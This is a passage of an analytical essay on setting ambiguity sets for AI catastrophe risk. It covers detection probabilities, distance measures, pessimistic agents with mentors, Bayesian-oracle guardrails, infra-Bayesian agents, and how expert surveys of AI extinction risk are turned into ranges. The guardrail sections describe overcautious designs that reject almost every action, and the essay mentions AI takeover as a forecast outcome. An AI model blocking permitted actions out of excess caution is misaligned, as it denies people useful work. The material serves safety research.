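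Balter and Pelsser never run the test. They do not use past data to set the radius because the analyst has already used those data to build the reference model, and because the past may not resemble the future. T is the period over which she expects no structural break. This makes the radius easier to interpret than ε, but she has to predict when the next break will come.

### A catastrophe that can happen only once

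Applying a radius from macroeconomics to an AI catastrophe would be a mistake. With a reference probability of 1%, a radius of 2.78 nats includes every probability up to 73%. But the consumption model spreads that radius over many quarters, at about 0.014 nats each. If we treat the release as one quarter, the highest probability included is about 3.1%. Neither reading is obviously right, so the analyst has to redo the detection calculation for the catastrophe.

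Suppose the release happens once and everyone sees whether a catastrophe follows. From that single outcome, a statistician must decide whether the chance was 1% or some higher number q. The best she can do is to choose 1% if nothing happens and q if there is a catastrophe. If the truth is 1%, she is wrong 1% of the time. If the truth is q, she is wrong whenever nothing happens, which has probability 1 − q. The detection error probability is

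(0.01 + 1 − q) / 2

At a threshold of 20%, this admits every q from 1% to 61%. Probabilities below 1% are also admitted, since one outcome can barely distinguish them from 1%. The worst-case cost of release is then 30.5, against 1 for delay. Lowering the reference probability to one in a million only reduces the upper limit to just over 60%, so the reference model is almost irrelevant, as it was under contamination.

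The government must decide before the release, before it has seen even this one outcome. With no observations, the detection error probability is 50% for every alternative, so the set runs from 0% to 100%.

More observations would shrink the set quickly. The figures below assume that releases are independent and equally likely to cause a catastrophe, with the reference probability at 1% and the threshold at 20%.

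| Releases on record | Highest probability in the set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% |

The ceiling therefore depends mainly on how many past releases count as comparable. An analyst who thinks a new AI system is much like the thousand before it gets a ceiling of 1.6%. (If none of the thousand caused a catastrophe, she should also lower her reference probability.) Another analyst, who thinks the system's abilities make it the first of its kind, gets 61%. The detection calculation doesn't settle their disagreement about AI, so the bound reflects it.

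Near misses, failed safety tests and smaller accidents are more common than catastrophes, and governments can use data on them to rule out some alternative models. But a record of near misses alone cannot distinguish two models that agree on how often near misses occur and differ only on how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. The detection error probability for such a pair stays at 50% however long the record is.

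The calculation is correct about the data, because one outcome can't rule out a 61% chance. But the data's failure to rule out a model is not enough reason to plan for it. In the consumption example that step is fairly small, because the hard-to-detect model lowers growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point a quarter, which many economists would find believable anyway. For a one-off catastrophe, the same step raises the probability from 1% to 61%, which almost nobody who started at 1% would find believable.

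### Good's check on the worst case

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952 that a worst-case solution is reasonable if and only if the prior behind it is reasonable according to your own beliefs. This test requires no data. Hansen and Sargent use his sentence as an epigraph in both *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty* (2016) and *Prices of Macroeconomic Uncertainties with Tenuous Beliefs* (2017).

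To apply the test to the release, the government finds the prior that makes release look worst and asks whether it could believe that prior. A worst case of 3% might pass, but one of 61% would fail for anyone whose best estimate is 1%. By Good's standard, that worst case would then not justify the recommendation to delay, though delay could still be the right choice for other reasons.

In their 2017 paper, Hansen and Sargent make Good's advice calculable with Chernoff entropy, a measure of how hard it is to tell models apart statistically. They use it to set the penalty θ and, after solving a problem, to judge whether the worst-case model is plausible. Some of that judgment is still informal. The investors in their example come to fear that weak growth will persist and strong growth will fade, although every parametric model they started from treats good and bad times alike. Hansen and Sargent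 note that a check like Good's would involve judging whether this asymmetry is believable.

Good's standard was a person's beliefs, while Chernoff entropy measures how well data could distinguish two models. The two standards can agree when there is a long record, because most people should stop believing a model that 235 quarters of data would clearly reject. They give different results for a catastrophe that can happen only once, where 61% passes the detection test but fails Good's.

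Good's check partly brings back the problem that robust methods were supposed to solve. If the government can say that 3% is believable and 61% is not, it already has a rough upper limit in mind and could have used that as the bound. Still, it is often easier to recognise an unreasonable number than to name the largest reasonable one, and Good asks for a verdict on one prior at a time. The check is inconvenient because the prior can change with the problem. A government that uses the penalty version and accepts a worst case of 3% would have to repeat the check if the stakes doubled and the worst case became 8.6%.

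### Other measures of distance

Relative entropy is one of many measures of how far apart two distributions are, so a radius is meaningless unless the analyst names the measure. Balter and Pelsser convert their bound, at the conventional error rates, into several measures. A bound of 3.08 in relative entropy becomes 1.57 in variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, and about 468 in a chi-squared distance, which squares the differences.

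*Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) shows that the choice of distance also affects behaviour. Melo studies a person who must spend attention gathering information before choosing and does not fully trust her prior. The ambiguity set can be a ball under any of a large family of distances. Under relative entropy, the worst-case prior keeps some probability on every state, unless the radius is so large that the set includes a prior under which disaster is certain. Some other distances allow a worst-case prior that gives the good states zero probability.

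The set linked to Average Value-at-Risk, a financial measure of the average loss in the worst share of cases, lets each state's probability rise to at most a fixed multiple of its reference value. Suppose the reference model gives 90% to no harm, 9% to minor harm and 1% to catastrophe, and the multiple is 20. The worst case then gives 20% to catastrophe, 80% to minor harm and 0% to no harm. For some distances in another family, the Cressie-Read family, Melo shows that only losses above a certain threshold affect how a person values a choice. When distances from that family also determine the cost of information, the person may completely rule out some options in some states, which never happens under the standard entropy-based cost.

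The choice of distance matters a lot for rare catastrophes. Each set in the table below is just large enough to let a 1% reference probability rise to 5%, and the columns show the highest probability it allows for events with smaller reference probabilities. The chi-squared distance here divides each squared difference by the reference probability, and this version belongs to the Cressie–Read family.

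| Distance | Reference 0.1% | Reference one in a million | Reference zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation distance | 4.1% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Relative entropy | 2.0% | 0.54% | 0% |
| Chi-squared | 1.4% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Fixed multiple (5 times) | 0.5% | 0.0005% | 0% |

All four sets give the same ceiling for a 1% risk, but for a risk of one in a million the ceilings range from five in a million to 4%. An analyst who chooses between them is judging how wrong a very small estimate could be. If she thinks tiny probabilities usually come from engineers who have overlooked something, she should prefer variation distance, which behaves much like contamination. The fixed multiple is the better choice if she thinks estimates tend to be wrong by a similar factor whatever their size.

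Hansen and Sargent favour relative entropy for a more practical reason. In their 2016 paper, they call it the most tractable member of the Cressie–Read family for decision problems. They also find a plain ball inconvenient for including the specific rival models a decision maker worries about, so they adjust the distance until the set contains those models and others that are statistically close. An analyst of AI risk could do the same with a model in which the chance of catastrophe is 5%, but she would then have to explain why she included that model and not one in which the chance is 10%.

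## AI agents that plan for the worst of several models

An analyst who uses an entropy ball can look at the worst case and redraw the ball if the result seems absurd. An AI agent that makes thousands of decisions needs a rule that automatically redraws the set for each one. In the best-known designs, the agent uses its own probabilities to choose which models to keep.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that learns from rewards. It starts with a list of world-models, which are rival descriptions of how the world responds to its actions, and gives each one a prior probability above zero. At every step, the agent does the following:

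1. It updates the probabilities of the world-models by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models from most to least probable.
3. It keeps models from the top of the ranking until their total probability exceeds a threshold, β.
4. It applies the maxmin rule to the models it has kept, with expected reward as the measure of value, and follows the policy that comes out best.

The threshold β therefore sets the bound of the ambiguity set. Suppose an agent faces the choice between release and delay, with these four models:

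| World-model | Posterior probability | Running total | Result of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | No harm |
| B | 0.07 | 0.97 | No harm |
| C | 0.02 | 0.99 | Catastrophe |
| D | 0.01 | 1.00 | No harm |

At β = 0.95, the agent keeps only A and B. The worst-case loss is 0 for release and 1 for delay, so the agent releases. At β = 0.98, A and B together fall short of the threshold, so the agent adds C to the set. The worst-case loss from release rises to 50, and the agent delays. The decision switches at β = 0.97. An agent that averaged over all four models would put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and be indifferent between releasing and delaying.

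The models left out always have a total probability below 1 − β, so if the probabilities of the models that predict catastrophe add up to 1 − β or more, at least one of those models must be in the set. This gives β a clearer meaning than the radius of an entropy ball has. Cohen and Hutter treat β as a confidence level, and they expect a 99% pessimistic agent to act on a pattern in its environment roughly when it is at least 99% sure that the pattern is real.

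However, a model can enter the set without becoming more probable. Suppose a programmer replaces B with four variants that agree about release and each have a probability of 1.75%. C, still at 2%, now ranks second, so it enters the set even at β = 0.95. The agent delays, although the chance of catastrophe is still 2%.

Evidence can also remove a model from the set abruptly. Suppose the system is half as likely to pass each of two tests under C as under the other models. If it passes both, the probability of C falls to about 0.5%. A and B then total 98.5%, so C leaves the set at β = 0.98 and the worst-case loss from release drops from 50 to 0. With a contaminated prior, the same tests would lower the ceiling gradually.

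### What the agent's guarantee depends on

An agent this cautious might never try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, that sometimes chooses the next action. To decide when to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

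Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help goes to zero. Their main safety theorem is that, for any event that has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it, even if its designers never thought to describe it.

The proof depends on a pessimistic twin of the true world-model. The twin makes the same predictions as the truth until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can separate the two models, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed. As long as the twin's probability is above 1 − β, it belongs to the set, and every action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either finds a better action or asks the mentor. This gives

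chance that the agent is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / (prior probability of the twin)

If the twin's prior probability is 2%, a β of 0.98 gives a limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing, and a β of 0.999 gives a limit of 5%. If the prior probability is one in a million, a limit of 5% requires a β of 0.99999995.

The theorem also assumes that the true world-model is on the agent's list, that the true mentor policy is on a similar list, that real rewards stay above some positive minimum, and that the models are complex enough to recognise E. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true model. But if the twin starts a thousand times less probable than the truth, its probability cannot exceed 0.1% before E happens, however long the mentor acts.

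Much therefore depends on the prior, which in this line of research is usually based on simplicity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI", favours theories that fit the data and are simpler, for instance by having a shorter description. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit in the program describing it. A twin that takes ten more bits to describe than the truth is then about a thousand times less probable. That figure comes from program length, and nobody has estimated how dangerous E is.

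### A guardrail that looks for a cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to a guardrail, a program that checks another AI's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. They compare the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Using the highest estimate of harm from any member would be safe, but some members are much less credible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which members to ignore.

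The rule goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. In the example above, C has a probability of 0.02 and the running total is 0.99, so its share is about 2.02%. The guardrail therefore drops C at α = 5% and keeps it at α = 2%. It then takes the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a second threshold, the maximum acceptable risk.

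The two rules can disagree when many theories predict the same disaster. Suppose ten theories, each with a probability of 0.2%, replace model C. The pessimistic agent at β = 0.98 must still keep at least one of them. The guardrail at α = 2% rejects all ten because it applies its threshold to each theory separately, so its estimate omits the combined 2% chance of catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. As long as it does, the guardrail's estimate of harm is never below the true value. If the true theory has a prior probability of 2% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.1%.

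They also give a rule with no α, for data that are independent draws from one unchanging source. This rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and its estimate is sure to be high enough only after some unknown amount of data. Before then, the estimate can fall when a theory predicts more harm. Suppose A, the leading theory, predicts a 1% chance of harm. Its product is 0.009, which is less than C's 0.02, so the guardrail uses C and estimates harm at 100%. If A instead predicted a 3% chance, its product would be 0.027, so the guardrail would use A and estimate harm at only 3%.

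To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues built a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the episode. The agent considers 1,024 theories of how rewards work, which it initially treats as equally likely. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, a guardrail with α near 1 rejected few actions, and the agent often died. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. Because the true theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, the theorem provides no guarantee in this game unless α is below about 0.1%, and a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.005%. Bengio and colleagues list preventing such excessive caution as an open problem.

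### Successors without a set of models

Two designs from 2026 drop the search for the worst plausible model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that uses a single posterior probability of harm. It withholds an answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, relative to staying silent, by more than a threshold. If the probability of harm were 1% with silence and 2% with an answer, the difference in log-odds would be about 0.70. People still set the threshold, but it now limits how much risk an answer may add instead of determining which theories count. The safety theorem measures harm by the system's posterior and does not establish whether that posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

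Ebtekar and Cohen keep the mentor but replace the set with a single average over all models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from a novel action but could lose a lot. It hands control to the mentor when its expected value falls to −1 or below.

L therefore sets a cut-off on probability. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so it must hand over control once p reaches 2/(L + 1). At L = 99, that is 2%, the probability of model C. Raising L to 999 lowers the cut-off to about 0.2%. The agent has no ambiguity set and maximises ordinary expected value, yet a very bad imagined outcome can make it as cautious as an agent that plans for the worst case in a very inclusive set.

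Guaranteeing that the agent won't be the first to cause an event requires doubling L for each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. The guarantee covers good new events as well as bad ones. As Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge, an agent that avoids everything its mentors would never bring about may be unable to achieve results beyond their abilities.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

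The guarantees for the pessimistic agent and the 2024 guardrail hold only if the true model is on the list. That is hard to believe for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced in 2020, is meant to avoid this assumption. Its hypotheses can be sets of models, and the agent uses maxmin within each set without weighting the members.

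Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. Each member of a set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and values a plan with return f at

λ × E_μ[f] + b

The plan's value is the lowest of these figures. After an observation, each member keeps only the futures that are still possible, and the value of the excluded futures is added to b. This keeps later choices consistent with the original plan. A member that gave the observation a low probability stays in the set, but its scale shrinks, so differences between its remaining futures matter less.

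Designers can combine hypotheses in a classical mixture, which weights and averages them as a Bayesian would, or in a "Knightian" mixture, named after the economist Frank Knight, which puts them in one set without weights. If models A to D formed a Knightian mixture, C would make the agent delay at the outset whether a Bayesian gave C a probability of 2% or 0.002%.

In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second, and it may change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls the second arm. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one combination of the ranges' endpoints, some of which choose the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose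 the second. Aryal and colleagues chose the ranges and used them both to build the game and to inform the agent. If they had started the first arm's range at 0.41 instead of 0.3, the infra-Bayesian agent would have chosen the first arm, but the uniform Bayesian would still have chosen the second.

A second experiment includes a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts safe and risky worlds in a Knightian mixture, but uses ordinary probabilities to learn about the arms. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than the best policy for the true world.

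| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The Bayesian occasionally hits the trap, but if its regret is about 600 in one world out of a hundred, that adds only 6 to its average.

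The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of −1,000 on each pull of the trapped arm. With those numbers, pulling the better-paying arm loses 9.6 per pull in a risky world, and avoiding it loses 0.4 per pull in a safe one. A Bayesian who knew which arm paid more would therefore avoid it if she gave the risky world a probability above 4%. Any prior above 4% would lead to the same caution as the infra-Bayesian agent's, so we can't infer a particular probability from the agent's behavior.

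### Who chose the models?

Aryal and colleagues chose the two kinds of world before the agent learned anything and drew every test world from them. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a Bayesian has the wrong weights, but it does not test the problem that motivates infra-Bayesianism, a world missing from the agent's list.

Suppose there were also a third kind of world, in which the trap is on the lower-paying arm. For an agent that knows which arm is which, the worst-case average would be 0.7 − 10, or −9.3, on the better-paying arm and 0.3 − 10, or −9.7, on the other. An agent that has to pick one arm would switch to the better-paying one, which it avoided before. (If it could randomise, it would split its pulls evenly.) The switch would happen even if everyone thought the new kind of world was extremely unlikely, because a Knightian mixture cannot represent that opinion.

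To exclude the new world using β or α, a designer has to choose a cut-off above its probability, and the world can return to the set if evidence makes it more probable. In the infra-Bayesian design, she leaves it out of the program, and nothing the agent observes later can put it back. She might leave it out because she thinks it unlikely, but she might also have run out of computing power or never have thought of it.

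## Ranges of expert estimates of AI catastrophe

The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent has to list the possible worlds herself. A government worried about AI could instead ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, and use the range of their answers as its ambiguity set. If the answers ran from 0.1% to 20%, the set would contain every probability in that range. This is the most common proposal for AI risk. It appeals because the government doesn't have to invent an ε or a radius, and both ends of the set come from people who have thought about the subject.

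Whoever builds a range from expert estimates still has to choose the experts, word the question and reduce the answers to a lower and an upper bound. In one study with 22 participants, these choices can put the upper bound anywhere from 2% to 55%.

### The estimates

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics, mostly over a year or two. The others were experts on AI and other dangers. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe more than five times as high as superforecasters did. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

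*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a 2023 follow-up meant to explain the gap. Eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants read each other's arguments and debated for eight weeks. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse that leaves world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

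The largest survey of AI researchers also dates from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, of whom 1,321 answered one version of a question about extinction. Kauk (2026) gives the full spread of those 1,321 answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

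Three sources are more recent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed the attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the May–June 2026 results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that the institute surveys repeatedly.

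| Estimates | Panel | Event | Deadline | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, June–October 2022 | 169 superforecasters and experts | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Medians: superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, April–May 2023 | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | Medians: 0.12% and 20%. All answers: 0.0001% to 55% |
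| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median: 5%. Middle 90%: 0% to 70%. All answers: 0% to 100% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 experts | Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Late 2030 | Mean: 21.5% |
| Survey of AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people at a meeting | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity from any cause | 2100 | Median: 25%. Middle half: 14% to 50%. All answers: 5% to 95% |
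| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts in LEAP | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years in an AI-related catastrophe | 2100 | Medians: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The rows describe different events, so the last column doesn't show that expert opinion runs from 0.12% to 25%. A loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe for Saeri and colleagues, while a collapse in the 2023 study has to last a million years. The February 2026 question doesn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

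The tournament and LEAP estimates are the most comparable, since both use a threshold of 10% of humanity within five years and a deadline of 2100. But the same panel gave both of LEAP's figures, 2% if AI progress until 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. (A later section explains how such scenarios are defined.) An analyst who used "2% to 10%" as her ambiguity set would include uncertainty about the pace of progress but none of the disagreement among the experts.

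### Who is on the panel

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people based on the forecasts they were likely to make. The sceptics had all given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The recruiters expected everyone in the concerned group to put existential catastrophe above 10%. They found this group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and a wider search for AI safety and generalist researchers. This is a good way to study a disagreement, but if an analyst uses 0.12% and 20% as the ends of an ambiguity set, her range partly reflects the recruiters' cut-offs.

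Other panels are self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of a Harvard event answered a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Some of this gap comes from differences other than who attended. The Harvard question added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey. Still, people who spend an evening on AI extinction are probably more worried about it than most. The organisers of the February 2026 meeting gave a similar warning about their own respondents, who work on existential risk and so have probably already concluded that it deserves attention.

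Grace and colleagues chose respondents by a more neutral rule. They contacted researchers who had recently published at any of six venues, paid them to take part and revealed little about the subject in advance. Only 15% responded, but checks for response bias found nothing that would change the results much. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk did give higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, so a panel limited to such researchers will tend to produce a higher range. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could raise or lower estimates of catastrophe, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful could see it as more useful, more dangerous or both.

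A narrow range can also mean that the panel members have copied from the same sources. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 large language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written. A government that used this panel instead of the AI researchers would get a much smaller ambiguity set, but it would have learned almost nothing new about AI.

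Human experts also copy one another's estimates. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study doubled a forecast because most people's were higher, and cited the wisdom of crowds. The Delphi method encourages people to revise their answers after seeing those of others. The narrower range that results is an improvement if the original disagreement came from a misread definition, but it reflects no new information if people simply deferred to the majority. Keeping the answers anonymous should make such deference less common.

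### From a list of answers to two ends

Once the analyst has collected forecasts, she has to decide how to convert them into a range. Rosenberg and colleagues publish every participant's final forecast, so we can compare three methods on the same 22 forecasts. The sceptics' were 0.0001%, 0.0001%, 0.02%, 0.07%, 0.1%, 0.12%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.1% and 2%. The concerned group's were 2.4%, 9%, 10%, 17.5%, 18%, 20%, 30%, 30%, 30%, 35% and 55%.

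For the sake of the arithmetic, suppose that these are probabilities of the catastrophe in the release example, which costs 50 units.

| Method | Range | Worst expected cost of release |
|---|---|---|
| Use every answer | 0.0001% to 55% | 27.5 |
| Cut at about the 10th and 90th percentiles (drop two answers from each end) | 0.02% to 30% | 15 |
| Use the two group medians | 0.12% to 20% | 10 |

The government would delay under all three ranges when delay costs 1 unit. If delay cost 12 units, it would still delay under the first two ranges but release under the group medians.

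Using the full range of answers lets a single person set each end. In the 2023 study, the lowest initial forecast was a typing error, ten times smaller than the forecaster intended. Another participant, who finished at the same 0.0001%, admitted choosing the number of zeroes "with frankly very little in the way of logic". These low answers hardly matter for the release decision, because maxmin uses only the top of the range. But the top is also one person's answer, and it fell from 65% to 55% when that person revised it.

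Adding an expert can't raise the lowest estimate or reduce the highest, so the full range either stays the same or gets wider. Asking more experts can therefore never make the government more confident. Its ambiguity set depends on how many experts it asks, even if expert opinion as a whole stays the same.

Suppose that 5% of AI researchers would answer above 70%, which is roughly the share of Grace and colleagues' respondents who did. If the analyst invites n researchers at random, the chance that at least one answers above 70% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

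| Researchers invited | Chance that the top of the range is above 70% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 22 | 68% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

The estimates of 1,321 researchers already spanned the full range from 0% to 100%. An ambiguity set with those bounds excludes no probability, so the government would learn nothing from it.

Trimming the extreme answers protects the range from typing errors and from people who misunderstood the question. It also means that an outlying answer counts only as being above or below the bound, no matter how extreme it is. In the 2023 study, the two highest answers were 35% and 55%. If both had been 100%, the top of the trimmed range would still have been 30%.

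That is a serious drawback when most experts have overlooked a danger, as with the flaw in the Brookhaven accelerator's safety argument. Trimming a panel of 22 at the 10th and 90th percentiles discards a warning from two people. On the other hand, most outlying opinions are not discoveries, and trimming removes them along with those that are.

A trimmed range also depends on the mix of people on the panel. Suppose the analyst invites nine times as many sceptics, who give the same answers as the original eleven. With 99 sceptics and 11 concerned members, dropping the top 10% removes every concerned member, and the range becomes 0.0001% to 2%. If she instead invites nine times as many concerned participants, dropping the bottom 10% removes every sceptic, and the range becomes 2.4% to 35%. The two ranges don't overlap, although both panels contain the same opinions. The full range would be 0.0001%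 to 55% in either case.

**Using group medians.** In the 2023 study, every sceptic finished below every concerned participant, so using the two group medians as bounds gives the same range as dropping the five lowest and five highest answers. This hides a lot of disagreement within the concerned group, whose estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%. The analyst also has to decide what the groups are. If she combined all 22 people into one group, she would have a single median of 2.2% and no range.

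A confidence interval around a mean estimate shows how precisely a survey has estimated the average opinion of experts like its respondents, not how much those experts disagree. Saeri and colleagues, for example, give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around their mean of 21.5%. With four times as many experts, the interval would be about half as wide, even if the experts disagreed as much as before. If half of a very large panel said 1% and the other half said 42%, the interval around the mean of 21.5% would be very narrow and would not include anybody's answer.

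All of these methods use each expert's best guess and ignore how unsure the expert is about it. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in forecasts across their questions. The other half is uncertainty within each expert's own forecast. The split may be different for catastrophe, because some LEAP questions ask for a date or a quantity, and a probability already expresses doubt about whether an event will happen. But an expert who says 20% might not be surprised to learn that a better-informed person would say 40%. If the analyst asked all the experts for a range and took the lowest and highest figures mentioned, her set would be wider still. (Belief and plausibility intervals, the subject of the next section, are another way to combine experts who are themselves unsure.)

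### How the question is worded

Some changes in wording change the event being estimated, so the answers should change too. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same small group about several bad outcomes. In the table below, "severe harm" means that AI causes extinction, cuts the population by more than half, or leaves the typical country's average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Event | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
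|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm within the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median is about 170 times the sceptics' in the first row but only a third higher in the last. The sceptics also see a substantial chance of severe harm from AI, but they place most of it after 2100. An analyst could get a narrow range by asking about the next thousand years, but that range would be little help to a government deciding whether to release a system this year.

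The definition of the event also explains the revision at the top of the full range. The participant who went from 65% to 55% had come to see a 10% chance that AI would take over without driving humans extinct. Such a takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe in the 2023 study unless civilisation also collapses. It could well count as "severe disempowerment" in Grace and colleagues' survey, so the same person might still have answered 65% there.

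Experts can also interpret the same question differently, which accounts for some of the spread in their estimates. In the February 2026 survey, one respondent did not count a future as "disempowerment" if human preferences still had a major influence on it, while another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts may have focused on different kinds of harm, since a risk could qualify as catastrophic through deaths, financial losses or damage to democracy. They also warn that small changes to these definitions could move individual risks across the 10% level they highlight.

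Other changes in wording affect forecasts even though they should make no difference. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was by particular years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. In another part of the survey, the forecast for when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans was 2047, while the forecast for when they could do the same for every *occupation* was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, although Grace and colleagues point out that the questions also differed in other ways.

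The evidence on catastrophe itself is more mixed. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about extinction. The question in the table, about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, had a median answer of 5%. Another asked about the same outcome arising from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and had a median of 10%. The second median should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to that outcome. However, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The median doubled mainly because people like to answer in round numbers. If the analyst's ambiguity set ended at the median, a few people moving from 5% to 10% could double its upper end.

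Members of the public are much more suggestible. Grace and colleagues cite results from the 2022 tournament's organisers, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. Giving examples of the odds of other rare events lowered the estimates by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they work with numbers, but nobody seems to have run the same test on them. Until someone does, a government can't be sure how much the examples on a survey form affect the bottom of an expert range.

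### Is the analyst only reporting disagreement?

A defender of expert ranges can say that the analyst makes no judgment about AI when she reports that 22 people gave answers between 0.0001% and 55%. Her statement is only about their answers, so it remains true whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, and she can report the 55% answer without endorsing it.

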